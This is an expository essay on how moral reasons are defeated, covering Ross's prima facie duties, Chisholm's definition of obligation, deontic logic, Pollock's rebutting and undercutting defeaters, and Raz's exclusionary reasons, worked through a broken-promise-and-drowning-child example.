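# Exceptions in Moral Argument: How Reasons Are Defeated and How Binding Obligations Are Derived

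## From moral reasons to a verdict: the problem and the basic terms

Much moral reasoning moves from a general principle, such as "keep your promises" or "help people in danger", to a conclusion about what someone ought to do. People usually take this step without noticing it, but a further fact about the situation can overturn the conclusion, even if the principle supported it well. Moral philosophers, legal theorists and logicians have studied how this happens and what a person has to settle before concluding that she really ought to do something.

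Suppose you have promised to dine with someone this evening. Call that fact P. It supports the conclusion that you ought to go to the dinner. On the way, you pass a canal where a child is drowning. Call that fact C. Nobody else is near, and if you rescue the child you will miss the dinner. Almost everyone would judge that you ought to save the child and that you no longer ought to go to the dinner. Yet you did promise, and "keep your promises" still looks like a sound principle. We want an account on which P supports going to the dinner, and P and C together support saving the child, without rejecting either principle as false.

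### Ross on prima facie duty

The classic account is from the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross. In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) discussed nearly the same case, in which one could break a promise to meet a friend for some trivial purpose in order to prevent a serious accident or help its victims. He thought two simple theories mishandle it. As Ross read Kant, the duty to keep a promise has no exception for relieving distress, so you would have to walk on to dinner. G. E. Moore held that our only duty is to produce as much good as possible, which gives the right verdict about the drowning child but for the wrong reason.

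Against Moore's reason, Ross imagined that keeping a promise to A would give A 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would give 1,001 units to B, to whom one has promised nothing, with everything else equal. Moore's theory makes it a duty to break the promise. Ross thought that on reflection we would reject this, and that only a much larger difference could justify breaking it. A utilitarian can reply that everything else is never equal, because every broken promise damages people's trust in promises. Ross answered by counting that damage too and raising B's benefit until breaking the promise still produces slightly more good overall. Moore's theory again makes it a duty to break the promise, and the judgement against doing so is unchanged. If that is right, there is a reason to keep a promise apart from the good that keeping it does.

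Ross called this kind of counting "prima facie duty". An act is a prima facie duty when it belongs to some morally significant kind, such as keeping a promise, and would be your duty if it belonged to no other such kind. Dining falls under what he called fidelity, and saving the child under beneficence. Duty proper is what you actually ought to do, and it depends on all the morally significant kinds to which the act belongs. Later writers speak of what one ought to do "all things considered". Ross compared prima facie duty and duty proper to forces and motion. Gravity gives a body a tendency to move in one direction, but where the body goes depends on every force acting on it. He added that the moral relation, unlike the physical one, is not causal.

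Ross admitted that "prima facie duty" is a poor label. It sounds like a kind of duty, but it refers only to something that bears on duty. It also sounds like a first impression that may turn out to be illusory, whereas Ross meant an objective feature of the situation. As evidence, he thought that someone who justifiably breaks a promise in order to relieve another's distress feels compunction, though not shame or repentance, and recognises a duty to make it up to the promisee. If the promise had only seemed to count, the promisee would be owed nothing.

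Many philosophers now describe prima facie duties in terms of reasons. Olsen (2015), in *Variations on Some Rossian Themes*, proposes that a person has a prima facie duty to do something just when there is a moral reason for her to do it. Ross did not use the phrase "moral reason", but what he wrote about prima facie duties is also true of moral reasons: they differ in strength, and there can be a moral reason to do something that would be wrong. The chapter *What Are Prima Facie Duties?* denies that Ross had the present-day concept of a normative reason, but recommends restating his views with it. The restatement is enough for working out a verdict. It treats a prima facie duty as a contributory reason, which is a consideration that counts for or against an act without settling whether one ought to do it. Many authors call such reasons "pro tanto".

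### How Ross gets from reasons to duty

Ross separated the reasons from the verdict, so he had to explain how to get from one to the other. He described right acts as those that, of all the acts open to the agent, have the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness. He thought there were no general rules for estimating how stringent the various duties are, so the agent cannot find this balance just by adding and subtracting. He quoted Aristotle: "The decision rests with perception". The agent studies the situation as fully as possible and forms an opinion, which may be mistaken.

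Ross insisted that we cannot deduce the verdict from the principles of prima facie duty. He thought those principles were self-evident, like the axioms of arithmetic, but that a verdict such as "You ought to save this child, all things considered" is not. Nor does the verdict follow from the principles, because no further principle leads from a list of an act's right-making and wrong-making features to its overall rightness. Ross compared this to judging a poem, where we cannot deduce a verdict on the whole from a list of particular beauties and defects. The list of an act's features is also never complete, because any act will probably affect many people in ways the agent cannot foresee, and so will have some rightness or wrongness she does not know about.

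Critics have complained that Ross's view gives no guidance. McNaughton (1996), in *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?*, replies that Ross rejected a fixed ranking of duties but did not treat them all as equal at the start. Ross wrote that promise-keeping normally comes before benevolence, and gives way only when the good at stake is very great and the promise comparatively trivial. McNaughton points out that much of this needs no ranking. If fidelity is a separate reason, it decides the matter whenever the two acts would do about the same amount of good, and a benevolent act must do much more good to outweigh the promise. One could read "comparatively trivial" more strongly, so that no amount of good would justify breaking a solemn promise, but McNaughton doubts that this is attractive for promises. On either reading, Ross's view handles the running case easily, because a dinner engagement is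 a trivial promise and a child's life is a very great good.

*More Right than Wrong* argues, more radically, that Ross never makes sense of the relation between prima facie duty and duty proper, and that it would be better to drop duty proper and speak only of what we have most duty to do. That may well suit a theory built on degrees, but we would still have to work out which act we have most duty to do, and Ross's description of the right act does not supply a method.

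### Chisholm's definition of "ought"

The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm proposed a more structured definition in papers from 1964 and 1974. Nair and Horty (2014), in *The Logic of Reasons*, summarize it as the view that an agent ought to do something if and only if there is an undefeated reason for her to do it. They contrast this with the more general view that the reasons for the act must outweigh the reasons against it, which is closer to Ross's.

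Chisholm's own basic notion was requirement. He wrote pRq for "p would require q", where p and q are states of affairs: your promising to dine would require your dining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick Chisholm* gives his definition as follows (the symbol ∃ means "there is" and ¬ means "not"):

q is obligatory, all things considered = ∃p ( pRq & p occurs & ¬∃s ( s occurs & ¬((p & s)Rq) ) )

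In other words, something that has happened requires q, and nothing else that has happened, when added to it, leaves q no longer required. In the dining example, p is P and q is dining. P occurs and requires dining, which is enough for a prima facie obligation to dine. But C also occurs, and P and C together do not require dining. So C overrides the requirement, and unless something else requires you to dine, you have no all-things-considered obligation to do so. C also requires you to save the child, and C together with P still requires it. If nothing else interferes, you ought to save the child.

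Under this definition, somebody must still judge that P and C together do not require dining, so the judgement that Ross left to perception is still needed, now as a judgement about R. The definition also does not distinguish a fact that outweighs the promise (a rebutting defeater) from one that stops the promise from counting (an undercutting defeater). But it does make clear that you can conclude you ought to dine only if there is a requirement to dine and nothing overrides it.

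Chisholm held that prima facie obligations can conflict but all-things-considered obligations cannot. The formula alone does not guarantee the second claim, but it does if we add the modest assumption that no single state of affairs requires both something and its negation. Suppose p requires q, r requires not-q, and nothing overrides either requirement. Since r does not override the first requirement, p and r together require q. Since p does not override the second, p and r together also require not-q, which the assumption rules out. Philosophers who believe in genuine moral dilemmas will want to reject this assumption.

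### Why the inference is defeasible

Chisholm's last clause covers everything that occurs. If you know only that you promised, you cannot deduce that you ought to dine, because you have not ruled out every fact that might override the promise. People still reasonably draw that conclusion, and withdraw it when they learn about the child. Such an inference is defeasible, which means that its premises support its conclusion, but we may have to withdraw the conclusion when we add premises.

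Classical logic, by contrast, has a property that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* calls Monotony: if a conclusion follows from a set of premises, it also follows from any larger set that contains them. For example, "you ought to dine" follows from "whoever promises to dine ought to dine" and "you promised to dine", and it still follows if we add the premise that a child is drowning. The moral inference violates Monotony because P supports "you ought to dine", but P and C together do not.

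Adding the premise "and nothing overrides the promise" would make the argument deductively valid, but people can seldom establish that premise. Judges face the same problem because they have to decide on the incomplete facts that the two parties present, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* notes. According to the short history in John Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning*, the word "defeasible" entered this discussion through legal philosophy, when H. L. A. Hart used it in 1948. Pollock later developed Chisholm's idea into a general theory of reasons and their defeaters. Straßer (2025), in *Nonmonotonic Logic*, finds the same pattern in medical diagnosis and in the way scientists interpret experiments.

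An obligation is distinct from the reasoning about it. On Chisholm's definition, what you ought to do depends on what occurs, whether or not you know it. If the child was already in the water while you were still putting on your coat, and you could have got there in time, you were no longer obligated to keep the promise, even though you had no reason yet to think so. Your conclusion that you ought to go to dinner was reasonable but false. Ross similarly held that the right act is the one a person would see to be her duty if she knew everything, though she may deserve no blame for doing another.

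### Obligation in standard deontic logic

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission. It uses an operator O, so that OA means "it ought to be that A". The best-known system, standard deontic logic, rests on an analogy with necessity. Just as a necessary truth holds in every possible world, OA is true when A holds in every morally perfect world. Three rules come out of this picture:

- Closure: if A entails B, then OA entails OB.
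- Joining: OA and OB together entail O(A & B).
- No conflicts: OA and O¬A are never both true.

If A holds in all the perfect worlds, so does anything A entails. If A and B each hold in all of them, so does "A and B". As long as there is at least one perfect world, A and not-A cannot both hold in all of them.

The first two rules are hard to do without in simple cases. In an example from Nair and Horty, a law forbids driving faster than fifty miles an hour, so by closure drivers also ought not to exceed a hundred. In another, the law obliges Smith to join the military or perform alternative service, while her religion obliges her not to join the military. Combining the two obligations and applying closure shows that she ought to perform alternative service, which does not follow from either obligation alone. The picture of perfect worlds has a well-known problem with duties that arise from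 wrongdoing, such as the duty to apologise, as Chisholm's paradox shows.

### What happens when both principles are strict

Suppose we write the two moral principles as strict rules: if P, then O(dine), and if C, then O(save). P and C are both true. You cannot do both, so if we hold the circumstances fixed, saving the child entails not dining.

1. O(dine), from P and the rule about promises.
2. O(save), from C and the rule about rescue, and so O(not dine), by closure.
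3. O(dine and not dine), by joining.
4. O(X), for any X whatever, by closure, since a contradiction entails everything.

Line 2 already breaks the rule against conflicts. Dropping that rule does not help, because lines 3 and 4 do not use it. It still follows that you ought to save the child, that you ought to let the child drown, and that you ought to burn down the restaurant.

We could block line 3 by joining two obligations only when they are consistent with each other, but Nair and Horty show that this natural repair is not enough. From O(dine), closure gives O(dine or burn down the restaurant). This is consistent with not dining, so we may join it to O(not dine). The result entails that you burn down the restaurant, so by closure you ought to burn it down. The same steps produce an obligation to do anything compatible with not dining, and swapping the two conflicting obligations produces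 an obligation to do anything compatible with dining.

One could weaken closure or joining still further, and those who accept real moral dilemmas have reason to try, but this would mean giving up inferences like Smith's. Ross and Chisholm instead locate the problem in the step from P directly to O(dine). If P gives only a reason to dine, and C defeats that reason, line 1 does not follow. The remaining obligations, O(save) and O(not dine), are consistent, so the collapse does not start.

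That preserves the logic but leaves the moral questions open. One still has to work out how each further fact bears on the promise, including any threat that produced it, then state the exceptions and formulate the principles precisely enough to reason with. The next step is to determine which reasons remain undefeated and which of those prevails, before deriving the obligation and checking it against the case.

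## How to tell whether a fact outweighs a reason, removes it or weakens it

Suppose your host used a threat to make you promise to come to dinner. Many people would judge that you do not have to go. They would judge the same if there had been no threat but a child was drowning. The two facts work in different ways. The child gives you something more important to do, while the promise still counts as much as it did before. The threat affects the promise itself, which seems never to have counted, and it gives you nothing else to do.

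Chisholm's definition does not distinguish between the two cases, but the difference matters once a stranger pulls the child out of the water and you have to decide whether to carry on to dinner.

### Pollock's definitions

John Pollock drew the distinction for reasons to believe things. McGrath (2021), in *Undercutting Defeat*, sets out the mature version, from a book that Pollock wrote with Joseph Cruz. A reason, on this account, is a mental state M, such as a belief or an experience, on the basis of which a person could become justified in believing some claim Q. Three definitions follow:

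- Defeater: another state, M*, defeats M as a reason to believe Q if M and M* together are not a reason to believe Q.
- Rebutting defeater: a defeater that is a reason to believe that Q is false.
- Undercutting defeater: where M is the belief that P, a defeater that is a reason to doubt or deny that P would not be true unless Q were true.

If M is an experience, the last definition refers to having the experience instead of to P's being true. Pollock and Cruz also gave a simpler reading, in which an undercutting defeater is a reason to think that P does not guarantee Q in the circumstances.

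In McGrath's example, you believe a Buzzfeed report that a public official got someone to lie under oath. If you then learn that The New York Times and The Washington Post have independently reported that the official did no such thing, you have a rebutting defeater. Suppose you learn instead that Buzzfeed's reporters relied on a single anonymous source with a personal interest in the matter. This makes you doubt that Buzzfeed would have run the story only if it were true, without suggesting that the official is innocent. It is an undercutting defeater, which, in Pollock's phrase from *Justification and Defeat*, "attacks the connection" between the reason and the conclusion.

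To apply this to action, we replace mental states with facts, and the believed claim with the conclusion that you ought to do something. A fact defeats your promise if the promise and that fact together no longer support the conclusion that you ought to dine. The drowning child is a rebutting defeater because it gives you a strong enough reason to do something incompatible with dining. The threat is an undercutting defeater because it stops the promise from counting in favour of dining.

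The account of defeat changes in two ways when we apply it to ethics instead of belief. First, philosophers who discuss belief often assume for simplicity that all reasons have the same strength. We can't assume this in ethics, because rain is a reason to stay at home but hardly defeats a promise to dine out. Second, the connection between a reason and what it supports is different. A news report is evidence that something happened, whereas your promise helps to create an obligation rather than being evidence of one that exists anyway. An undercutting defeater therefore attacks the promise's power to count in favour of dining, and Pollock's test about what would be true unless something else were true does not directly apply.

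In *On Coerced Promises*, Chwang defends the judgement about the threat by arguing that a coerced promise adds no moral reason to those the promiser already has. If your host is ill and would be glad of a visit, that is a reason to go, and the threat may leave it in place. You could even have an obligation to dine, but it would not come from the promise.

### Facts that change a reason without being one

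Ethicists have their own terms for these effects, many of them from Jonathan Dancy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* divides the facts that affect reasons into two kinds of conditions, which turn a reason on or off, and two kinds of modifiers, which make it stronger or weaker.

| Kind of fact | What it does | Example from the dinner case |
|---|---|---|
| Enabler | Makes something a reason that otherwise would not be one | You understood what you were promising |
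| Disabler | Stops something from being a reason | The host threatened you |
| Amplifier | Makes a reason stronger | Nobody else is near the canal |
| Attenuator | Makes a reason weaker | The host nagged you for a week until you gave in |

A disabler is what Pollock would call an undercutting defeater. An attenuator need not defeat a reason by itself, but it can weaken the reason enough for a smaller competing one to outweigh it. The nagging example is debatable, since some people will think a week of nagging leaves a promise exactly as binding as before.

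Some facts seem to go further and reverse a reason. If someone would enjoy doing something, that is normally a reason to help them do it. But Dancy held that if what they would enjoy is humiliating people, their enjoyment is a reason not to help.

Such cases may not need a fifth row in the table. Cullity (2002), in *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons*, argues that enjoyment stops being a reason when the thing enjoyed is bad. He also argues that a more specific fact, that an act would inflict suffering on others for one's own enjoyment, always counts against the act. If he is right, the apparent reversal consists of two changes, since enjoyment no longer counts in favor of the act and a different reason counts against it.

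Carla Bagnoli gives a gentler example of a double effect in *Defeaters and Practical Knowledge*. You have promised to return a borrowed book, and the owner decides to give it to you. The gift ends your obligation to return the book and also makes returning it discourteous, because you would be refusing a present. So it helps to ask separately how a new fact affects the old reason and what else it supports.

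### Does the fact support a contrary act?

One test is to ask what the new fact would support if you had promised nothing. The drowning child would still be a reason to get into the canal, and you cannot do that and be at the dinner, so the child looks like a rebutting defeater. The threat would not in general be a reason to be somewhere else at eight o'clock, so it looks like an undercutting one.

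The same test works for beliefs. *Undermining Defeat and Propositional Justification* (Melis 2016) lists cases of each kind. In one, you remember leaving a book on the desk but now see that it is not there, which suggests that your belief is false. In another, a logician tells you that your apparent proof of a theorem contains a mistake, but the theorem may still be true.

The answer is often messier for actions. A threat may give you a reason to stay at home, either to keep away from a dangerous person or to avoid rewarding extortion. If the host might still carry out the threat, it also gives you a reason to go. To see how the threat affects the promise, we have to set these reasons aside. Suppose the host has become harmless and will never know whether your absence had anything to do with the threat. The threat then gives you no reason to stay away, but the promise still does not seem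 to bind you.

A fact that does not support a contrary act may still affect a reason in several ways. If someone promised to be somewhere only after a week of nagging, the nagging is not a reason to be elsewhere, but it may have weakened the promise rather than removed its force. Joseph Raz's "exclusionary reasons", which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons, also do not support a contrary act.

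### Would the reason bind again if the other option disappeared?

Suppose a passer-by reaches the child before you do. You still have the same reason to go to dinner, and nothing now outweighs it. In the case of the threat, there is no competing option to take away. Even if you had nothing else to do that evening, that promise would not oblige you to go.

This question works well for separating weakened reasons from removed ones. If the nagging only weakened your promise, you still ought to go when you have nothing else to do that evening. The weakening makes a difference when you also have a reason to do something else, such as keeping a friend company.

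The test should take away the option but keep the fact, and it is easy to remove both by mistake. Suppose you and your host both understood that your promise to come to dinner would lapse in an emergency. Then a drowning child releases you from the promise, so the child is a disabler. If we imagine the evening without the child, the promise binds again, but it would also bind again if the child had merely outweighed it. So we should keep the emergency and take away only your chance to help, for example by supposing that the child is in the water behind a locked gate and rescuers are already climbing over it. You now ought to go to dinner if the child merely outweighed the promise, but you are still free not to go if the emergency released you.

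Even this version cannot settle every dispute. John McDowell held that when virtue requires something, the requirement "silences" the reasons on the other side. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, eating a third donut would be gluttonous, so the fact that it is delicious is no reason at all to eat it. Someone could say the same about your promise while the child needs you. If you could no longer help the child, the requirement that silenced your promise would be gone, and the promise would count again. But we would expect the same result if the child's need had merely outweighed the promise.

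The encyclopedia's objection to McDowell comes from close cases. Suppose the reasons for refraining from eating the donut only just outweigh the reasons for eating it. On McDowell's view, once refraining is required, the reasons for eating vanish altogether. It is hard to believe that they would vanish because they were very slightly weaker.

### Do you owe anything afterwards?

After rescuing the child, you should explain to the host why you broke your promise, and perhaps offer to come another evening. Ross took this kind of remaining obligation as evidence that the promise still counted, even though breaking it was justified. After ignoring the coerced promise, you owe the host nothing, and any apology should come from the host.

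The test works only for reasons that involve owing something to somebody. The encyclopedia describes Sarah, who has promised to visit her mother but would get more rest at home. If she goes, she owes no one an apology for the lost rest. Yet the rest was a real reason to stay, and the promise outweighed it.

The test can also mislead in the other direction, because you can owe an apology for something other than breaking the promise. Suppose the host's sister knew nothing about the threat and spent the afternoon cooking for you. You may well owe her an apology because she relied on you, but Cullity lists other people's reliance as a reason separate from promising, so owing her an apology does not show that your promise to the host was binding.

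Whether a sensible person would think about a reason may also be a poor test of whether it has force. Cullity, in *Weighing Reasons*, points out that we often have good grounds for keeping a real reason out of our thoughts. Sometimes another reason is so obviously decisive that deliberating would be ridiculous. Sometimes we know that we tend to exaggerate reasons of a certain kind. An athlete in training may do best to disregard pain and obey the coach, though the pain is still a reason to stop. Cullity disagrees here with Mark Schroeder, who holds that facts about the weight of reasons are facts about correct deliberation. Nobody standing at the edge of the canal should be thinking about dinner, but if Cullity is right, this shows only that they should not waste time, not that the promise has lost its force.

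### Sturgeon, Casullo and how undercutting works

Scott Sturgeon is a prominent critic of Pollock's account of undercutting defeaters. His *Undercutting Defeat & Edgington's Burglar* bases its main objection on the case of a milk taster, which McGrath has since tidied up. In McGrath's version, the taster judges that some milk is fine. She thinks she is judging by taste alone, but she is actually judging by smell alone. Someone then tells her, falsely, that she is having random hallucinations of smell.

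She now has a reason to think that her experience of smell does not guarantee that the milk is fine. Pollock thinks this is how undercutting works. But Sturgeon thinks that her belief about the milk is still justified, because she does not think she based it on smell. If she knew that she had, she would have to give it up. Sturgeon concludes that evidence against a source undercuts a person's belief only if she is also committed to the belief being based on that source. Rebutting defeaters do not require this further commitment. *Understanding Undermining Defeat* (Melis, 2014) develops a similar contrast, on which undercutting defeaters prompt a person to reflect on how she formed her belief.

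In *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters* (2018), Albert Casullo defends Pollock and argues that rebutting and undercutting defeaters do not work in fundamentally different ways. McGrath reports one of his arguments. Suppose one source justifies you in believing something, and another justifies you to the same degree in believing the opposite. Sturgeon has to say that the second source can defeat the first even if you don't believe that the degrees are equal, since he thinks rebutting defeaters work without beliefs about one's own beliefs. Casullo therefore sees no reason to require such beliefs for undercutting.

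McGrath agrees that rebutting does not require higher-order beliefs, since otherwise it would be hard to explain how young children and animals, who may lack the concepts for such beliefs, could have rebutting defeaters. But he thinks Sturgeon has identified a real kind of defeat and misclassified it as undercutting. If you wrongly believe that you are relying on an unreliable source, you have a reason to distrust your belief, even if its actual ground is perfectly good. This reason does not challenge the connection between that ground and your conclusion, so McGrath counts it as a third kind of defeat, which he calls "higher-order defeat". He thinks Pollock is roughly right about beliefs that we infer from other beliefs, but that his account has trouble with beliefs that we do not infer, such as many perceptual ones. *Dualism about undercutting defeat* (2024) also takes a middle position,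 on which the answer depends on what is being defeated.

This seems right about the milk taster, who has learned something bad about the ground of her belief without knowing that her belief rests on it. Whether we still call her belief justified depends partly on whether we are judging that ground or how sensibly she has responded to what she knows.

The dispute changes little about reasons for action. Whether the threat voids your promise depends on the threat and the promise, not on your opinion of why you are going, so everyone in the dispute can deny that the coerced promise is a reason to dine. But the dispute can affect whether you are justified in believing that you ought to go. Suppose you think you ought to dine because the host is lonely, when in fact only the promise persuades you. Then you learn that promises made under threat do not bind. Sturgeon's view suggests that your belief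 stays justified until you realise what it rests on. On Pollock's view it has already lost its support, and McGrath would presumably agree, since you inferred the belief from the promise. Anyone checking a moral conclusion should therefore first find out which reason they are actually relying on.

### Did the threat remove anything?

So far we have supposed that the promise would have been a reason, and that the threat stopped it from being one. Atomists about reasons reject that description because they hold that a feature that is a reason in one situation is a reason with the same direction and strength in every other. On their view, your reason for keeping an ordinary promise is that you freely promised, not just that you promised. You did not freely promise to have dinner with this host, so there was never a reason for the threat to remove. Holists deny atomism, and usually say that "you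 promised" is the reason and the threat is a disabler.

The atomist can use the distinction in Cullity's *Weighing Reasons* between derivative reasons and the reasons they derive from. If a man's wife has gone into labour, that is a reason to take her to hospital, and so is the fact that the hospital is a safe place to give birth. But he cannot add these two reasons together, because both get their weight from the fact that going there is the most convenient way to make sure she gives birth safely. Both reasons are derivative, and they depend on circumstances, because her being in labour would not be a reason to go there if the hospital were unsafe. The reason they derive from could still be the same everywhere. Perhaps "you promised" is derivative in the same way.

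In a related debate about evidence, Daniel Muñoz's *Defeaters and Disqualifiers* (2019) proposes that some facts make evidence redundant without rebutting or undercutting it. For example, direct testimony may make redundant the testimony that reached you through several other people. Madison (2022), in *Disqualifying 'disqualifiers'*, replies that the examples do not require a new category. We may not need one in ethics either, because derivative reasons already explain much of the redundancy there.

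Cullity's earlier paper sets out three arguments for the atomist's way of describing reasons:

- A fact can be a reason only if it is enough to make it the case that there is a reason. The bare fact that you promised is not enough, since you might have promised under threat.
- Raz argued that there must be an explanation whenever a fact is a reason in one situation and not in another. If that explanation is not part of the reason, then some of what matters in evaluating an act is not part of the reasons for or against it, which Raz found implausible.
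- Roger Crisp argued that the ultimate reasons are things like honesty and justice, which always count the same way. He made a related complaint in *Ethics without reasons?*, that Dancy's examples involve only non-ultimate reasons.

Cullity's reply starts from the premise that a reason must be able to motivate a rational person, and that what motivates her is what she would give, at least to herself, as the explanation of what she is doing. But explanations usually leave out whatever is normal. Suppose the trees beside a vineyard never flower before the grape harvest. Even if birds would have done less damage to the grapes had the trees flowered early, we would not explain the damage by saying that the trees had not flowered. Similarly, someone who keeps an ordinary promise does so because she promised. The fact that nobody threatened her is not part of her reason, even though a threat would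 have mattered.

This answers the first argument, because "she promised" can be enough for a reason in normal circumstances even if it is not enough in all circumstances. Against Raz, Cullity says that a fact can lie outside one reason and still belong to another. For example, malice is part of our reason for not doing malicious things, though not of our reason for doing enjoyable ones. Against Crisp, he says that he goes to the pub because he would enjoy it, not because it would be prudent, even if he would have stayed at home had it been imprudent. Cullity calls facts such as having promised "presumptive reasons", meaning that they are reasons unless something undermines them. His examples of undermined promises are promises with an evil purpose, but the argument extends easily to threats.

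An atomist does not have to be convinced. Cullity may have described how people think of their reasons, but the atomist wants to know which facts make a moral difference. Relying on what is normal is also a problem. In a town where half of all dinner invitations came with a threat, "nobody threatened me" might well belong in the explanation of why someone kept a promise, so by Cullity's argument it might belong in the reason. Cullity accepts that reasons can change when the background facts change. Still, a threat seems to affect a promise in that town the same way it does anywhere else, and it would be strange if it were a disabler only where threats are rare.

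Cullity is more cautious in *Weighing Reasons*. He grants that the most obvious examples of holism involve derivative reasons, and that explaining these examples tends to encourage the search for underlying atomistic reasons. He thinks the only fully convincing way to show that disablers exist would be to give a general account of which facts undermine which reasons, and that this account would have to explain a wide range of cases well.

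In one of Cullity's examples, a commander orders a soldier, Jeremy, to take a tradesman's van. The tradesman competes with Jeremy's brother, so taking the van would help the brother's business. Cullity suggests that this benefit is no reason at all for Jeremy to take the van, because Jeremy is acting for the army and not for himself. He acknowledges that this claim needs an argument. He takes up that argument in *The context-undermining of practical reasons* (Cullity 2013) and concludes that one fact can deprive another of its status as a reason in at least three ways, although such claims face substantial obstacles.

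The Stanford encyclopedia suggests that holism may now have the upper hand, and says that the most widely endorsed argument for it comes from special relationships. If you can save either your daughter Christy or both Amelia and Bedelia, most people think that you may save Christy. Holists say this is because her being your daughter amplifies your reason to save her. But an atomist could say that being her parent is an additional reason, and it is hard to see how the verdict alone could decide between the two explanations.

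Attenuators are more awkward for atomists. If nagging someone into a promise slightly weakens the reason to keep it, and shouting weakens it more, the atomist has to include in the reason how free the person was to refuse, as in "you promised, and you were about this free to refuse". That is possible, but people would hardly recognise it as their reason for going to dinner.

Neither atomists nor holists have to treat every reason alike. Cullity accepts that some facts always count the same way, and Crisp says much the same about causing suffering to a non-rational being. Particularists make the further claim that reasons vary so much that there are no true moral principles. In the case of your dinner, the atomist and the holist agree that the coerced promise contributes nothing, but they will write the principle differently. A holist can say "keep your promises, unless somebody forced you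 to make them", while an atomist will prefer "keep the promises you freely made".

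## Promises and orders to disregard reasons

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought that a reason can be defeated even if it still counts and isn't outweighed, because a person can have another reason not to act on it. He introduced these "exclusionary reasons" in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975) and argued that promises, orders, decisions and rules often provide them.

### Colin's promise

In Raz's example, Colin has promised his wife that in all decisions about their son's education he will act only for their son's interests and disregard every other reason. He must now choose between a private school and a state school. Some of the reasons below come from Raz's text, which Kiesewetter (2024) quotes in *Exclusionary Reasons and the Balancing View of Ought*, and the rest come from Nair and Horty's retelling.

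| Reason | School it favours | Does the promise exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| The private school offers an excellent education | Private | No |
| The son would meet a more varied group of friends there | Private | No |
| Colin could not leave his job to write a book if he chose the private school | State | Yes |
| His choice will influence other parents, some of whom could ill afford the fees | State | Yes |
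| The fees are high | State | Yes |
| Choosing a private school might undermine his support for public education | State | Yes |

Suppose the reasons for the private school have a combined weight of 5 and those for the state school 7. Without the promise, Colin ought to choose the state school. But the promise requires him to set aside everything except his son's interests, which leaves only the reasons for the private school, so he should choose that. In Raz's words, "one should act for the weaker rather than the stronger reason which is excluded".

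The verdict depends on exactly what the promise covers. If the fees would leave the family unable to afford a decent home for the boy, the cost would affect his interests, and the promise would not exclude it.

Hatzistavrou (2012), in *Motivation, Reconsideration and Exclusionary Reasons*, distinguishes two models of exclusionary reasons. On the "motivational" model, an exclusionary reason is a reason not to be motivated by certain other reasons. On the "consideration" model, it is a reason not to consider them. Raz favoured the motivational model and saw nothing wrong with going through the excluded arguments for amusement, provided one does not act on them. On this model, Colin may daydream about his book during the school tour, as long as he does not choose the state school in order to write it.

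Orders work in a similar way on Raz's view. In Cullity's example of the soldier and the tradesman's van, the commander's order would be a reason to take the van, and also a reason not to refuse on certain grounds, such as the soldier's own opinion that the plan is unwise. Raz thought that obligations in general have this double structure, and called them "protected reasons". Heuer (2023), in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, sees it as an advantage of this account that it explains why obligations seem to restrict our freedom. On this account, your promise to dine would be a reason to go, and also a reason not to stay away because there is a good film on television, though it would hardly be a reason to disregard the drowning child.

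### Is an excluded reason still a reason?

John Horty thinks exclusion is a familiar kind of defeat. He and Nair interpret exclusionary reasons as undercutting defeaters that apply to action instead of belief. If Rachael tells you that Eric is unreliable, you should disregard what Eric told you, and Colin's promise should lead him to disregard his book in the same way. This interpretation has the advantage of using one mechanism for both belief and action. It can also preserve Raz's idea that exclusion does not depend on weight, because Horty dropped Pollock's requirement that an undercutting defeater be at least as strong as the reason it undercuts.

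Snedegar (2019), in *Competing Reasons*, rejects the identification of exclusion with undercutting, as did Raz. An excluded reason is still in force, unlike a coerced promise. If Snedegar has promised to choose a school only for the quality of its education, the higher fees at one school are still a reason to prefer the other, although he should not take them into account. Whiting (2017), in *Against Second-Order Reasons*, makes the same distinction but argues that exclusionary reasons do not exist. With the weights above, undercutting would reduce the total for the state school from 7 to 0, whereas exclusion leaves the total at 7 but forbids Colin to act on the reasons that make it up.

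The two readings differ on whether regret makes sense. Whiting imagines that Kelly has promised to meet Dave at the pub but has a stronger reason to go to the cinema. If she goes to the cinema, she may regret breaking her promise. If Dave had released her from it, this regret would make no sense. Exclusion should resemble the case in which Dave did not release her. Colin can regret not writing his book as much as he would if his son's education had simply outweighed it. If the promise had undercut the book as a reason, he would have nothing of that kind to regret.

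It seems obvious that Colin can regret giving up the book, which favours Raz. But Horty could reply that a fact may stop being a reason for one thing while remaining a reason for another. Perhaps the promise stops the book from being a reason to choose the state school but leaves it as a reason for regret. This undercutting would be narrower than the kind produced by release from a promise to go somewhere, which removes both the reason to go and the reason to be pleased about going.

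Praise is harder to judge. Suppose Colin breaks his word and chooses the state school out of concern for the poorer parents. If the promise undercut that concern, it was no reason for his choice, and he gets no credit for acting on a good reason. If the promise only excluded it, he acted on a real moral reason that he ought not to have acted on, and we might admire his concern while blaming him for breaking the promise. Jordan (2018), in *Exclusionary Reasons, Virtuous Motivation, and Legal Authority*, finds it hard to reconcile the exclusion of moral reasons with an attractive account of moral motivation. Jordan prefers only outweighing and disabling, which keep a closer connection between what we have most reason to do, what moves us and what we deserve praise for. Yet it does not seem absurd to both admire and blame Colin, since people sometimes break promises from good motives.

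The readings also differ on whether Colin can be obliged to act against the balance of reasons. If the promise undercuts reasons, he cannot, because it changes the balance itself. On Raz's original view he can, because the reasons for the state school remain stronger.

Whiting shows that someone who believes in exclusion cannot also hold that we ought to do whatever we have most reason to do. Suppose Kelly has promised to choose her daughter's school on educational grounds alone. Those grounds favour school A, but Kelly's career gives her stronger reasons to choose school B. She has most reason to choose B, and most reason to decide on educational grounds. It would follow that she ought to choose B on educational grounds, which makes no sense because those grounds favour A.

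### Can you act for a reason for a reason?

Whiting's main objection is that nobody could follow an exclusionary reason. He starts from the idea that reasons must be able to guide us, so if a fact is a reason for you to do something, you must be able to do it for that reason. Colin's promise is supposed to be a reason to choose a school for his son's sake, and not for the sake of the book. Colin must therefore be able to choose for his son's sake because he promised to. Whiting thinks this is impossible. We can do something for a reason, but we cannot have that reason as our motive on the basis of a further reason, and we cannot refrain from acting for a reason on that basis either.

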